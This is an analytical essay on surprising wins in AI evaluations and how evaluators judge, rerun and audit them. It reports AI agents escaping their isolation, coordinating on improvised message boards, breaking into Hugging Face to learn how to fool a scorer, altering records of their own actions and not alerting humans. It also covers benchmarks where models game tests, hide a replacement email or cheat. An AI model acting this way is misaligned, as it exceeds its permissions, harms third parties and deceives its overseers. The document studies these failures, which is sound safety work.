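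OpenAI reported the episode as reward hacking and gave two interpretations of it. It described the behavior as benign and typical of the troubleshooting it expects from models. It also saw in it "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking", because the model had gathered more resources when its goal proved impossible and used them in an unexpected way. (Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources.)

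OpenAI researcher Max Schwarzer was more enthusiastic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's new ChatGPT o1 model 'cheated' on an impossible test* quotes his post, which counts the episode among the model's "best moments" and says the model broke out of its host virtual machine. His description goes further than the system card, in which the model gains control of processes on that machine but does not escape from it. OpenAI added that its security did not depend on the barrier the model had crossed.

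The setup mistake created the opening, but the model still had to notice it and work out how to use it. Unlike the BrowseComp answer file, misconfigured networks also exist outside tests, where attackers find them, so the same move could work on a real system with the same mistake. Investigating a failure and changing plans would be useful in many more situations.

The run is no evidence that the model had the ability being tested, because the program it was supposed to break into was not running. OpenAI kept its rating of the model's cybersecurity risk at "Low". The run does show that the model was disposed to keep going when the intended task was impossible, but not that it would knowingly break a rule. In 2026, a commenter on the LessWrong post *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* argued that surprises of this kind had stayed within the implied rules of a hacking contest until an incident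 that summer.

Three months later, OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) for the finished o1 reported that the company no longer saw the reward hacking it had seen in o1-preview on these tasks. But OpenAI had also updated its evaluation methods, so the change could have come from the model or from the test.

OpenAI treated other surprises in the same tests differently, counting them as successes. Most of the solutions that o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini found were shortcuts that the contest organizers had not foreseen. In one puzzle, a model used a simple technique, although the organizers had intended an advanced one and the published solutions showed only that. Counting this as a success was reasonable because the model had still broken the program it was supposed to break, and a real attacker would also choose the easier method.

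### Removing the fault and running the test again

The most direct check is to remove the flaw that the winning move exploited and see how much of the win remains. *Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write kernels, describes such a flaw in KernelBench. The scorer ran the correct program first and the model's kernel second, and the kernel could reuse memory that still held the correct answers, so a kernel that calculated only part of the result could pass. The fix was to run the kernel first. Any kernel that passed before but fails now had depended on the leftover answers.

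A rerun like this can show that the move depended on the fault, but not whether the same fault exists elsewhere. Rewording the airline's policy stopped Opus 4.5 from using the gap without showing how many real companies have policies with similar gaps. A failed rerun also doesn't show that the system lacked the skill, because the system may need that skill only when there is a gap to find.

Evaluators can get an early warning with less effort by comparing a model's scores on different tests. During one of Poolside's training runs, a model's score on SWE-bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend to about 64%, which would have put it first on the leaderboard. Its scores on other benchmarks did not rise, so the staff suspected a shortcut and soon found one. A gain that appears on only one test probably comes from something peculiar to that test, though it could be a real but narrow improvement.

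### Reproducing the opening somewhere realistic

Evaluators can also try the winning move outside the test. Lange, Sun and colleagues ran their fastest kernels on inputs with different dimensions from those used in development. The kernels for two simple operations lost performance on the new inputs, but those for a block of ResNet, a well-known image-recognition network, kept their advantage. The original benchmark could not have revealed this difference because it tested each task on only one set of dimensions.

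Others have proposed making this check routine. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) recommends rejecting any kernel that passes on the published dimensions but fails on others it is supposed to handle. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* goes further by keeping a set of real tasks hidden from the agent and judging its optimized code on those.

For a security test, the equivalent would be to copy the misconfiguration into a realistic company network, with people defending it, and let the model try again. AISI partly did this when it treated its Zero Energy setup error as a foothold in the network, since real attackers do sometimes start with one. But even a perfect reproduction shows only that the move works where the misconfiguration exists, so somebody also has to find out how common the misconfiguration is.

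### Estimating how common the opening is

Suppose a share *q* of real targets has the opening, and the system finds and uses it with probability *s* when it is there. The system then succeeds against a random target with probability *qs*. Every target in the test has the opening, so the test measures only *s*. Across *n* independent real targets, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *qs*)^*n*.

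As an invented example, take a model that uses the opening in 30% of its attempts and tries 100 targets once each.

| Share of real targets with the opening | Chance of success per target | Chance of at least one success in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | Nearly 100% |
| 5% | 1.5% | 78% |
| 0.1% | 0.03% | 3% |

An attacker who doesn't care which company they rob could profit from an opening that only one company in 20 has. The owner of a single network would look at the middle column instead. For beneficial uses such as writing faster kernels, the average gain matters more than the chance of a single success, so a rare opening helps little.

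Ruling out rare openings takes a lot of data. If investigators inspect 60 randomly chosen systems and find the opening in none of them, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 5% of systems have it. In the example above, 5% was enough for a 78% chance of success. This kind of estimate also covers only one opening. If the skill transfers, the model may find others that nobody thought to count.

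### Measuring how much skill the move took

To find out whether a win took much skill, evaluators can give the same opening to weaker models, or to people with varying experience, and compare how often they find it and how much help they need. If a weak model does as well as a strong one, the win is poor evidence of exceptional skill, however worrying it is for the defenders. After an OpenAI model got out of its test environment in 2026, the security expert Thomas Ptacek, quoted in Willison (2026), argued that an openly available model from 2025 could have done the same with suitable software around it. He said people were surprised only because they assumed "OpenAI has sounder sandboxes". If he is right, the incident is stronger evidence about the defenses than about the model.

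One weakness of this check is that a move can look inventive when the model learned it in training. Hamin and Edelman point out that models may have had chances to learn reward-hacking strategies during training. A model that has practiced on hundreds of faulty scorers could quickly exploit another one without being very good at finding unfamiliar kinds of faults. Evaluators would need to test it on faults unlike those in its training, but an outside evaluator usually doesn't know what those were.

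## Does fixing the fault remove the ability?

When evaluators repair a test, they block one winning move but don't change the system that found it. If the system was good at finding unintended ways to win and inclined to use them, it still is, and it may find another, as Lenat and Eurisko did after the tournament directors changed their rules. To remove the ability, someone has to change the system or stop using it.

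This difference had serious consequences in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts many AI models and benchmarks online. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble since late May and had repaired the system the agents were misusing only days before the break-in.

Most of the evidence comes from two reports published on 26 August. OpenAI's report is a technical account of the whole affair. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied what the agents did and why, within dates that OpenAI chose. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organization.

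### How OpenAI treated the warning signs

Most of the agents ran on an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to be persistent and to cooperate with other agents. About 5% of those involved in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI meant each agent to be isolated from the others and from the open internet.

The trouble began during training on 12 May, when an agent needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note in a shared system asking any other agent to upload the file. Other agents began leaving notes too, and the system became an improvised message board. The agents were using access that OpenAI had given them for another purpose, so this took no hacking. Over the next two weeks, agents also got past their isolation and reached the internet. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access.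 But OpenAI says the leaders who handled the next stage of the trouble in July didn't know the board existed.

On 27 June, monitoring software flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced it to agents working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack and recover a secret string. They also found the message board. The staff on call still advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the evaluation. This mistake may have been easier to make because a hacking test normally produces activity that looks like an attack.

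On 4 July, the agents used the shared system so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day and found that somebody had taken control of the system. Staff removed the agents' access, closed the route they had found and rebuilt the system from scratch. The evaluations resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem.

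Accounts differ on whether OpenAI treated the messages as a problem. Fortune (2026), reporting on a conference talk by OpenAI in early August, wrote that the company had discovered the messages and tried to stop agents from posting more. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, describes the clearing of the board as only a side effect of rebuilding the system. This later account is more detailed and comes directly from the company. If it is right, the people in charge of the response never decided whether the agents' messages were a problem.

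The behavior came back almost at once. The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 9 p.m. UTC on 7 July, and according to OpenAI's log, an agent was on the public internet just after midnight. During 8 July, agents set up two new message boards, the second of which became the main one. The agent that started it did not know about the first. From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copied private data and code.

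OpenAI did not initially notice its own role in the attack. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether it had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI began shutting the evaluation down only after another alert, on 19 July. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the company learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

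OpenAI says in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its summary from the same day it says they "should have". There may have been other warnings too. The Stack quotes a Financial Times report that somebody had warned OpenAI, after earlier tests in which models escaped their environments, that its training approach could lead to an incident of this kind.

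It was reasonable to treat the July outage as a security incident. Security staff usually find out how an intruder got in, close that route and clean up, because they can't do anything about the intruder. Here the intruder was OpenAI's own model, and two days later OpenAI gave it more tasks of the same kind.

### Why the behavior came back

Rebuilding the shared system deleted the messages but not what the model had learned. OpenAI had trained the experimental model while agents had both the message board and unintended internet access. If an agent completes a training task by a forbidden route and the scorer doesn't detect this, training rewards that route and makes the model more likely to try something similar.

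OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model and found that agents probed systems outside their tasks more often as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, rose sharply. Late May was a much better time to act than July because OpenAI could have stopped rewarding the behavior while the model was still learning it.

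The ExploitGym tasks then gave agents a strong reason to look for other routes. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the 700 that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

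Agents were also more likely to join the message board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Persistence is useful on a hard task, but an agent that persists on an impossible task has a lot of time and no legitimate approaches to try.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Wijk and colleagues report an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be attacked through the flaw the task specifies. OpenAI's models had never solved 22% of the tasks, so either the estimate is too high or the models had "solved" some impossible tasks. The second explanation is plausible because OpenAI's scorer checked only whether an agent had the right string, not how the agent got it. If that explanation is correct, OpenAI had already been counting some unintended wins on ExploitGym as ordinary successes.

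OpenAI could have tried the repaired system on a few agents before resuming in full, as Luo and colleagues did with their repaired coding task. But a small trial can easily miss a behavior that rarely starts but then spreads. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents from 7 July. Once one had posted a message, others quickly found it and copied the idea.

Suppose one agent in 5,000 would start a message board on its own. The chance that at least one agent does so is about 2% in a trial with 100 agents, but about 98% in a full launch with 20,000. To learn more from the trial, evaluators could give the agents only tasks that no model has solved and look for earlier signs, such as agents exploring systems they don't need.

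### What the agents knew and wanted

About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the press had commonly described the attack as an attempt to cheat on the benchmark by stealing its answers. In early August, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) similarly wrote in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that the model took the easier path because it "didn't understand the difference" between solving the tasks and stealing a solution.

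Wijk and colleagues' findings contradict this account. Within hours of starting the main board, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret string for any task without doing it. Under their instructions, they would fail if they used any route except the specified flaw, and they believed the scorer would check. They spent most of their effort making a string obtained the wrong way look legitimate.

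The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so they could fool it. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents analyze the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and for about 60 it was the main motive. About 30 mainly wanted task solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these classifications closely, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

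The agents were wrong about the scorer, since OpenAI's version did not check how they got the strings. They could have passed by submitting the strings they already had, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

The agents also knew that the attack went beyond their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some agents refused to take part, and one vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to get access). But of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined. Only three to six agents in the whole set considered alerting a human, and none did.

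At least a fifth of the agents showed an interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% managed it in small tests. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. This is somewhat reassuring about their intentions, but people also rely on those records to find out what agents did.

The instructions already ruled out other routes and the agents understood them, so clearer instructions probably would not have solved the problem. The rule did influence their behavior, because they put their effort into disguising a violation instead of just submitting the string. Schneier was therefore right about the remedy, though wrong about the agents' understanding. He argued that if evaluators add a rule against stealing answers, a clever system can always satisfy the new wording in some other unwanted way.

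### The argument that OpenAI's isolation was at fault

Many security experts thought the main lesson was about OpenAI's defenses. Schneier called the incident "a major security failure". Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, objects in the company's *OpenFace* that a single vulnerable component separated the model from the internet. She wants containment that matches the ability being tested.

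"A system is either 'highly isolated' or it is not," Jake Williams, a faculty member at the security firm IANS Research, said in an interview quoted in solomonh's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face rogue AI agent attack*. Williams argued that what others might call an escape was a failure to build the test environment correctly. The computer scientist Cal Newport thought the real issue was "OpenAI's sloppiness" and saw no surprising new ability, since breaking into things is the task in ExploitGym.

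Schneier and Williams are right about the isolation, and OpenAI accepts that its controls needed strengthening. They made their criticisms before OpenAI disclosed the events of May and June, which make its defenses look even worse.

Schneier and Thomas Ptacek think many models could have done what these agents did, which would make the return of the behavior on 8 July more a sign of weak isolation than of skill. But the agents found and used several previously unknown flaws, which is harder than exploiting a familiar one.

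Running weaker models on the same tasks in the same environment would help settle this. GPT-5.6 Sol's small share of the activity can't replace that test, because OpenAI has not published how many agents it launched with each model. But there is reason to look beyond the repair even without exceptional skill, because a mediocre intruder that keeps trying is still a problem if the defenses have other gaps.

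OpenAI had also deliberately run the agents without the filters that block dangerous cybersecurity work, and without the instructions and software it uses in its products. This was justified for a test of what the models could do, as it was in AISI's Zero Energy evaluation, but the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol should behave this way far less often.

The purpose of the test does not explain the lack of monitoring, however. OpenAI already had software that read models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these evaluations. Unlike a filter that blocks actions, a monitor that only alerts staff doesn't change what a model can achieve in a test, at least until staff step in.

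The pattern looks clearer in hindsight than it did at the time. In May, a note asking for a missing file was one oddity among an enormous number of training runs. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it improved that monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so the estimate probably overstates what it could have caught then. The decision on 27 June is harder to excuse on the grounds of hindsight, because staff had by then connected the alert to both the evaluation and the message board.

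The two explanations are compatible. According to Live Science, the models acted with considerable autonomy, and OpenAI's security measures failed to contain them. The mistake in early July was to address only the security failure.

### What each remedy changes

OpenAI later went much further than the July repairs. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the experimental model. It also tightened the isolation, extended its monitoring and began training models to stop safely or ask for help when a task is impossible.

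| Remedy | Openings in the environment | What the model can do | What the model tends to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs of 5–6 July | Closes known ones | No change | No change |
| Stricter isolation | Closes known ones and some unknown ones | No change | No change |
| Product instructions and software | No change | Probably no change | Attacks on infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold |
| Training to stop at impossible tasks | No change | Probably little change | Should improve, if the training works |
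| Shutting down the model | No change | Takes the model out of use | Takes the model out of use |

The 100-fold drop comes from an evaluation that OpenAI built after the incident. Like the effect of strict instructions on GPT-5 in ImpossibleBench, it is a change in disposition, not ability. Even a large drop may not be enough when a company runs many agents. A 100-fold drop would leave seven of the 700 attackers, although seven agents might never have found one another or got as far as the 700 did.

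Shutting down a model is the most reliable way to stop it, but other models may have the same ability. On 19 July, agents running a different experimental model regained control of OpenAI's shared system, partly by using material that earlier agents had left. To prevent this, OpenAI would have had to clean up that material and restrict the second model as well.

The incident is strong evidence against treating a surprise only as an infrastructure fault when the same system will soon face the same kind of task. A repair can work and still leave the organizers with the same problem. OpenAI's engineers closed the route they had found, but the agents were back on the internet within hours of the restart.

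But we can't tell from one case how often this happens. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, and most of those patches may have worked. People know about this case because it ended in a break-in. Wijk and colleagues mention improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents, so the behavior is not unique to OpenAI, but a few known incidents aren't enough to estimate a failure rate.

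We also can't tell from this case whether a different response in May would have prevented the attack. OpenAI might have paused the training and discovered how much the model had learned, or it might have added another rule and carried on. To find out how often repairs are enough, developers would need to record every repair, including routine ones, and whether the same model later found another workaround.

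## Were the rules fixed in advance, and who judged the result?

In most of the disputed cases, the people who ruled on an unintended win already knew who had won. Control cut the count of sunken ships after the fleet was gone, and the Traveller directors banned repairs after Eurisko had used them. A rule that organizers write after a result is weaker evidence about that result than the same rule written beforehand, though the timing doesn't make either decision wrong.

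### Rules written after the result

The philosopher Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, described a version of this problem in mathematics. Euler had stated that for any polyhedron, a solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces:

8 − 12 + 6 = 2

A solid shaped like a picture frame with mitered corners breaks the rule:

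16 − 32 + 16 = 0

One way to save Euler's formula is to say that the frame is not a real polyhedron. Lakatos called this monster-barring. *Grappling with Monsters*, by Campbell, gives the typical wording, that a polyhedron "must be a solid without holes". The formula survives only because somebody changed the definition to exclude the counterexample. An organizer can protect a plan or a benchmark the same way, by deciding that a win was not a real win.

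The new definition may still be a good one. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist*, a 2009 blog post, points out that the formula did pick out a worthwhile class, the polyhedra that can be stretched into a sphere. Mathematicians have reasons to care about that class that are unrelated to rescuing Euler's formula. A rule added late to a war game or an evaluation needs a similar independent reason. The naval officer who rescored the battle in Millennium Challenge had one, because a simulator that cannot intercept air-launched missiles is faulty whichever side it helps.

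An invented example shows how much the organizer's freedom matters. Suppose half of all surprising wins depend on artifacts. One organizer follows a rule fixed in advance, which excludes 90% of those wins and mistakenly excludes 10% of the genuine ones. When this organizer throws out a win, the chance that it depended on an artifact is

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 90%

A second organizer writes the rule afterward and dislikes losing, so 60% of the genuine wins go as well. The chance is now only

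0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 60%

The two rules could have exactly the same wording.

The second organizer doesn't have to be dishonest. Whitmore (2016), in *Mental Models to Use and Avoid as a Data Scientist*, recommends a paper by the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken on what they call the garden of forking paths. They argue that choices made after seeing the data can mislead even researchers who chose their hypothesis in advance and didn't search the data for a result.

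In 1932, the physicist Dunnington guarded against biasing his own result while measuring the ratio of an electron's charge to its mass. According to *Blind Analyses*, a set of lecture slides, he did his calculations with a nominal value for one important angle and measured the true angle only when everything else was final. He warned that it is easy to look only for "those corrections and refinements which shift the results in the desired direction". Even if every correction is right, the result can still be biased because nobody looked for the others.

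Physicists now call this blind analysis. A computer disguises the data so that scientists can't see their result until they have mostly finished the analysis (Stanford News, 2015). MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) want other sciences to use it to filter out biased inferences. An AI evaluator could similarly ask reviewers whether a run broke the rules without telling them whether it passed or whose model it was. This would be much harder in a war game, because everyone on the control team knows that the fleet has been lost.

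### Why some judgment has to come later

Nobody can list every forbidden move in advance. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that even the most careful evaluators will miss some shortcuts, especially as tasks get longer and agents more capable. Somebody therefore has to read the records afterward and decide what happened.

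This reply is correct, but it only rules out fixing every detail in advance. Organizers can still set a general standard beforehand and decide who will apply it. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point to fraud and plagiarism, which people judge by shared expectations without listing every dishonest act. They give the example of an agent that has to prove a theorem and finds an existing proof. Reading it is fine if the user just wants a proof, but it is cheating if the user is interviewing the agent to see whether it can write one.

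Some people would accept any route that works. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends grading what an agent produced instead of the path it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that designers did not anticipate. It also says that an agent should have to actually solve the problem to pass. These recommendations conflict when a shortcut produces the right answer, as when an agent copies a bug fix.

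Kirgis and colleagues discuss the same objection, which they call "a win is a win". They reply that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave later, so evaluators need to know whether the agent would still succeed if the setting changed slightly. That is a good reason to read the records, but they don't specify how much change a success has to withstand. Organizers could usefully decide that before the test.

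### Does stating a rule change behavior?

Organizers would dispute fewer wins if participants reliably followed stated rules. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) used eight settings to test whether reasoning models follow them.

| Setting | What counted as an exploit |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Sharing a rating link less often with hostile customers than with friendly ones |
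| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose description is missing |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that suggests replacing the assistant |
| Sales | Logging an invalid sale to reach a quota |
| Coding, easy problems | Passing every test, including one that is wrong |
| Coding, hard problems | The same |
| Multiple choice, score revealed | Choosing a wrong answer that the grader will reward |
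| Multiple choice, reward for an action | Choosing a harmful action that earns a high reward |

Several of the measures are comparisons. For example, a model that left out the rating link for 30% of hostile customers and 10% of friendly ones would have an exploit rate of 20%. Comparing the two groups is sensible because a model might sometimes leave out the link by mistake.

The models came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, and each exploited most of the settings at least some of the time. xAI's Grok 4 had the highest average rate of exploits, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. The easy coding problems, the sales task and the multiple-choice questions with a revealed score produced the most exploits on average.

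Training seems to be part of the cause. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models from before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. The later model exploited more in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The increase averaged 301% in the coding settings and 43% elsewhere. Much of this kind of training uses coding problems, so the models may have learned the behavior from them.

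The researchers then told the models not to use the exploit, for instance not to write code that only fits the test cases. The exploit rate fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. It dropped almost to zero in the sales setting but often changed much less in the coding settings. Giving the models an honest alternative also helped in some cases. When the data-entry instructions told them to skip any task they couldn't do, Grok 4's exploit rate fell to 7% and every other model's to below 3%.

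These instructions were unusually well targeted because the researchers had built the exploits and could name them. They point out that an ordinary user could not do that and should expect a smaller effect. Many of the models are more than a year old, so the ranking is of little use for judging current ones.

Later work with broader warnings found mixed effects. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents data-modeling tasks containing a shortcut that raised the public score but failed on hidden data. In one task, the same devices appeared in both the practice data and the test data, so an agent could look up a device's past values instead of learning to predict them. A rule against such shortcuts lowered the average cheating rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Much of that drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24.4 percentage points. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate was 8.3 points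 higher with the rule, although each of its two rates is uncertain by about 10 points.

Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the small effect. For six of the seven agents, at least 88% of the runs in which the agent cheated contained some sign that it had recognized the problem. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they went made no difference.

Phan and colleagues got larger reductions by adding "Don't cheat!" or a request for the agent's own work, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when they asked for its own work. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that on three puzzle games, an explicit ban lowered the cheating rate for every model tested but didn't bring any model's overall rate to zero. Organizers should state the rule because doing so is easy and usually helps, but they will still need somebody to judge the questionable wins that remain.

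### Broken rules and unmentioned openings

A copied answer shows the same thing about an agent's ability whether or not copying was banned, but a ban affects what people can conclude about its disposition. Breaking a clear rule is evidence that the agent will disregard instructions, whereas using a loophole nobody had mentioned may show only that it reads instructions literally.

One chess test asked agents to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms", which an agent could reasonably take as permission to use a chess program. When Phan and colleagues later asked agents to demonstrate their chess ability against other players instead, cheating fell sharply. Some of the original wins were probably due more to the prompt's wording than to dishonesty by the agents.

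An agent can also show that it understood an unstated rule. In one CheatBench task, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess its skills. After seven rejected designs, it found where a colleague's work was stored and wrote that it shouldn't look because using the work would misrepresent its abilities. It opened the file in its next command. The instructions had not mentioned the file, but opening it after writing this is much better evidence of a bad disposition than most cases where an agent exploits a loophole without comment.

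Organizers sometimes break their own rules. Anthropic reports that in several of METR's tasks, the instructions were to reach a certain score, but the scorer passed only agents that exceeded it. As a result, models that followed the instructions failed and did worse than models that ignored the stated target. Organizers who want to punish rule-breaking should first check that the scorer matches the instructions.

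Stating every rule also has a drawback. Phan and colleagues leave some expectations implicit because a model can infer from an explicit ban that somebody is checking for exactly that act. A model that behaves well after making that inference may not do so in ordinary work.

### Who had an interest in the result

The rules for Millennium Challenge would have mattered less if a neutral party had applied them. In *Six Rules for Wargaming*, published in War on the Rocks, Gary Anderson and Dave Dilegge claim that independent analysts had studied the command's main concepts in smaller events and recommended scrapping them. They write that the command's response was to "get rid of the independent analysts" and have its own people provide better answers.

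This is a serious accusation, and they don't name the analysts or cite a document. Both men were also close to the critics. Anderson had served on Red's team, and Dilegge belonged to a Pentagon group that supported the exercise by playing adversaries. Their claim fits how the command treated the favorable rulings in Unified Vision, but their word alone isn't enough to establish it.

Anderson and Dilegge's account of who ran the exercise is more useful because it identifies a weakness that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The people responsible for the concepts oversaw Blue, Red and control, and concept writers also ran the analysis. If Red's success reflected badly on a concept, its developers could overrule the result. Anderson and Dilegge compare this to letting students grade their own tests. They add that control broke a promise to include Red's early successes in the analysis. This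 is slightly overstated, since the official report did record the loss of the carrier group, though in mild terms.

AI companies now sometimes bring in outsiders, but help set the terms. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and Wijk and colleagues' investigation of the Hugging Face attack both came with published conditions.

| | Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol | Investigation of the attack |
|---|---|---|
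| Scope | Mainly what the model could do | Seven agreed questions, within dates OpenAI chose |
| Access | The model, its full reasoning and a version with fewer safeguards | About 1,300 records of agents' runs, but not the main model |
| OpenAI's power over the text | Had to approve the post | Could remove any non-public information |

METR says that OpenAI reviewed the Sol post only for confidential material and that METR changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". This matters because METR had rejected its own three estimates and based its view of Sol partly on other scores that OpenAI supplied.

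The investigators of the attack had more freedom in some respects. OpenAI had planned to host them on its premises for two days but invited them back twice, for a total of six days, and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They state at the top of their report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise. This is a valuable safeguard because readers can't otherwise tell a harmless redaction from a damaging one.

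The agreed scope left out OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the attack and how the behavior had arisen in training, all of which could have embarrassed the company more. OpenAI did ask the investigators to add a question about whether the benchmark had contributed. The question was fair, and the benchmark had contributed, but this was also the question most likely to shift some of the blame to the test.

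Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, although agents running on Sol had taken part in the attack. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and one of its summaries didn't make clear that an agent had acted maliciously. The investigators couldn't rule out that Sol had lied to them.

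Even so, the report contains much that is bad for OpenAI, and the investigators had no concept of their own to protect, so their findings deserve more trust than a review by the team that ran the evaluation. But the lack of criticism on the excluded questions does not mean the investigators judged OpenAI favorably on them.

### Checking wins and failures equally

Even without knowing an organizer's motives, an outsider can ask whether the organizer blames the test as readily for welcome surprises as for unwelcome ones. The unwelcome surprise for a company testing its own coding model is an unexpected failure, and for the command in 2002 it was Red's win. Kernan told reporters about several simulator faults that had helped Red, but it was Van Riper who counted Blue's 67 surplus interceptors.

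Checking only a model's failures, or only its passes, can make a correct score wrong. Suppose a model can really do 50 of 100 tasks. Faulty tests wrongly fail it on 10 of those and wrongly pass it on 10 others, so its score is still 50. An auditor who checks only the failures and corrects all 10 mistakes will report 60.

Several of the best-known audits began with tasks that models had failed. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. Engineers found faults in about 82 of them, and the faults seem real. For example, one task's tests required a function name that the instructions never mentioned. If nobody could pass those 82 tasks honestly, the highest honest score on the 500-task benchmark would be about 84%, and the leading score was already 80.9%.

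That count covers only tasks that o3 struggled with, so it doesn't show how many tasks with faulty tests the models passed. But OpenAI also closely examined some successes. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning mentioned a detail from the software's later release notes. Further tests showed that OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models could all reproduce some of the official fixes from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark because of both the faulty tests and the memorized fixes, so it passes this check reasonably well.

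Kirgis and colleagues also started from failures when they audited the airline tasks in τ-Bench, an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark that Claude Opus 4.5 later got around. They looked for tasks that almost no agent passed, or that better agents failed more often, and found errors in 25 of the 50. Without those tasks, the average share that agents passed five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. This implies an average of only 1.6% on the faulty tasks:

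(20.8 × 50 − 40.0 × 25) / 25 = 1.6

Removing half the tasks was therefore bound to nearly double the score, whether or not the errors were real. The audit is convincing because the researchers checked each task by hand and the AI judges that made the first selection did not see whether the agent had passed.

Anthropic's advice treats failures and passes less evenly. If a leading model never passes a task in many attempts, Anthropic says, the task is probably broken. If a model passes everything, its main concern is that the benchmark has become too easy to measure progress. Its suspicion of the hardest tasks is justified. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research results, partly because the scorer rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". After corrections and a change of agent software, it scored 95%. But a task that every model passes can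 also be broken, for example because the answer is in a file. Anthropic also tells evaluators to read the records of many runs before trusting any score, and it reports that Claude gained an unfair advantage in some internal tests by reading the history of earlier attempts.

OpenAI's second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, came closer to treating both kinds of error equally. It estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. The faults include tests that reject correct work and tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass. Five engineers reviewed each suspect task and formed their own views before seeing the AI's analysis. They judged that 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks had weak tests, compared with the AI reviewers' 4.1%. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation to use the benchmark.

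The published figures suggest there are more suspicious wins to examine. The engineers judged 34.1% of the tasks broken, and 24.7% of all tasks had faults other than weak tests. The best model failed only 19.7% of all tasks, so it must have passed at least 5% of them, or about 37 tasks, despite instructions or tests that should have made an honest pass harder. Some of those passes may be lucky guesses or good inferences from the surrounding code, but others may come from memory or copying. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because of copied solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

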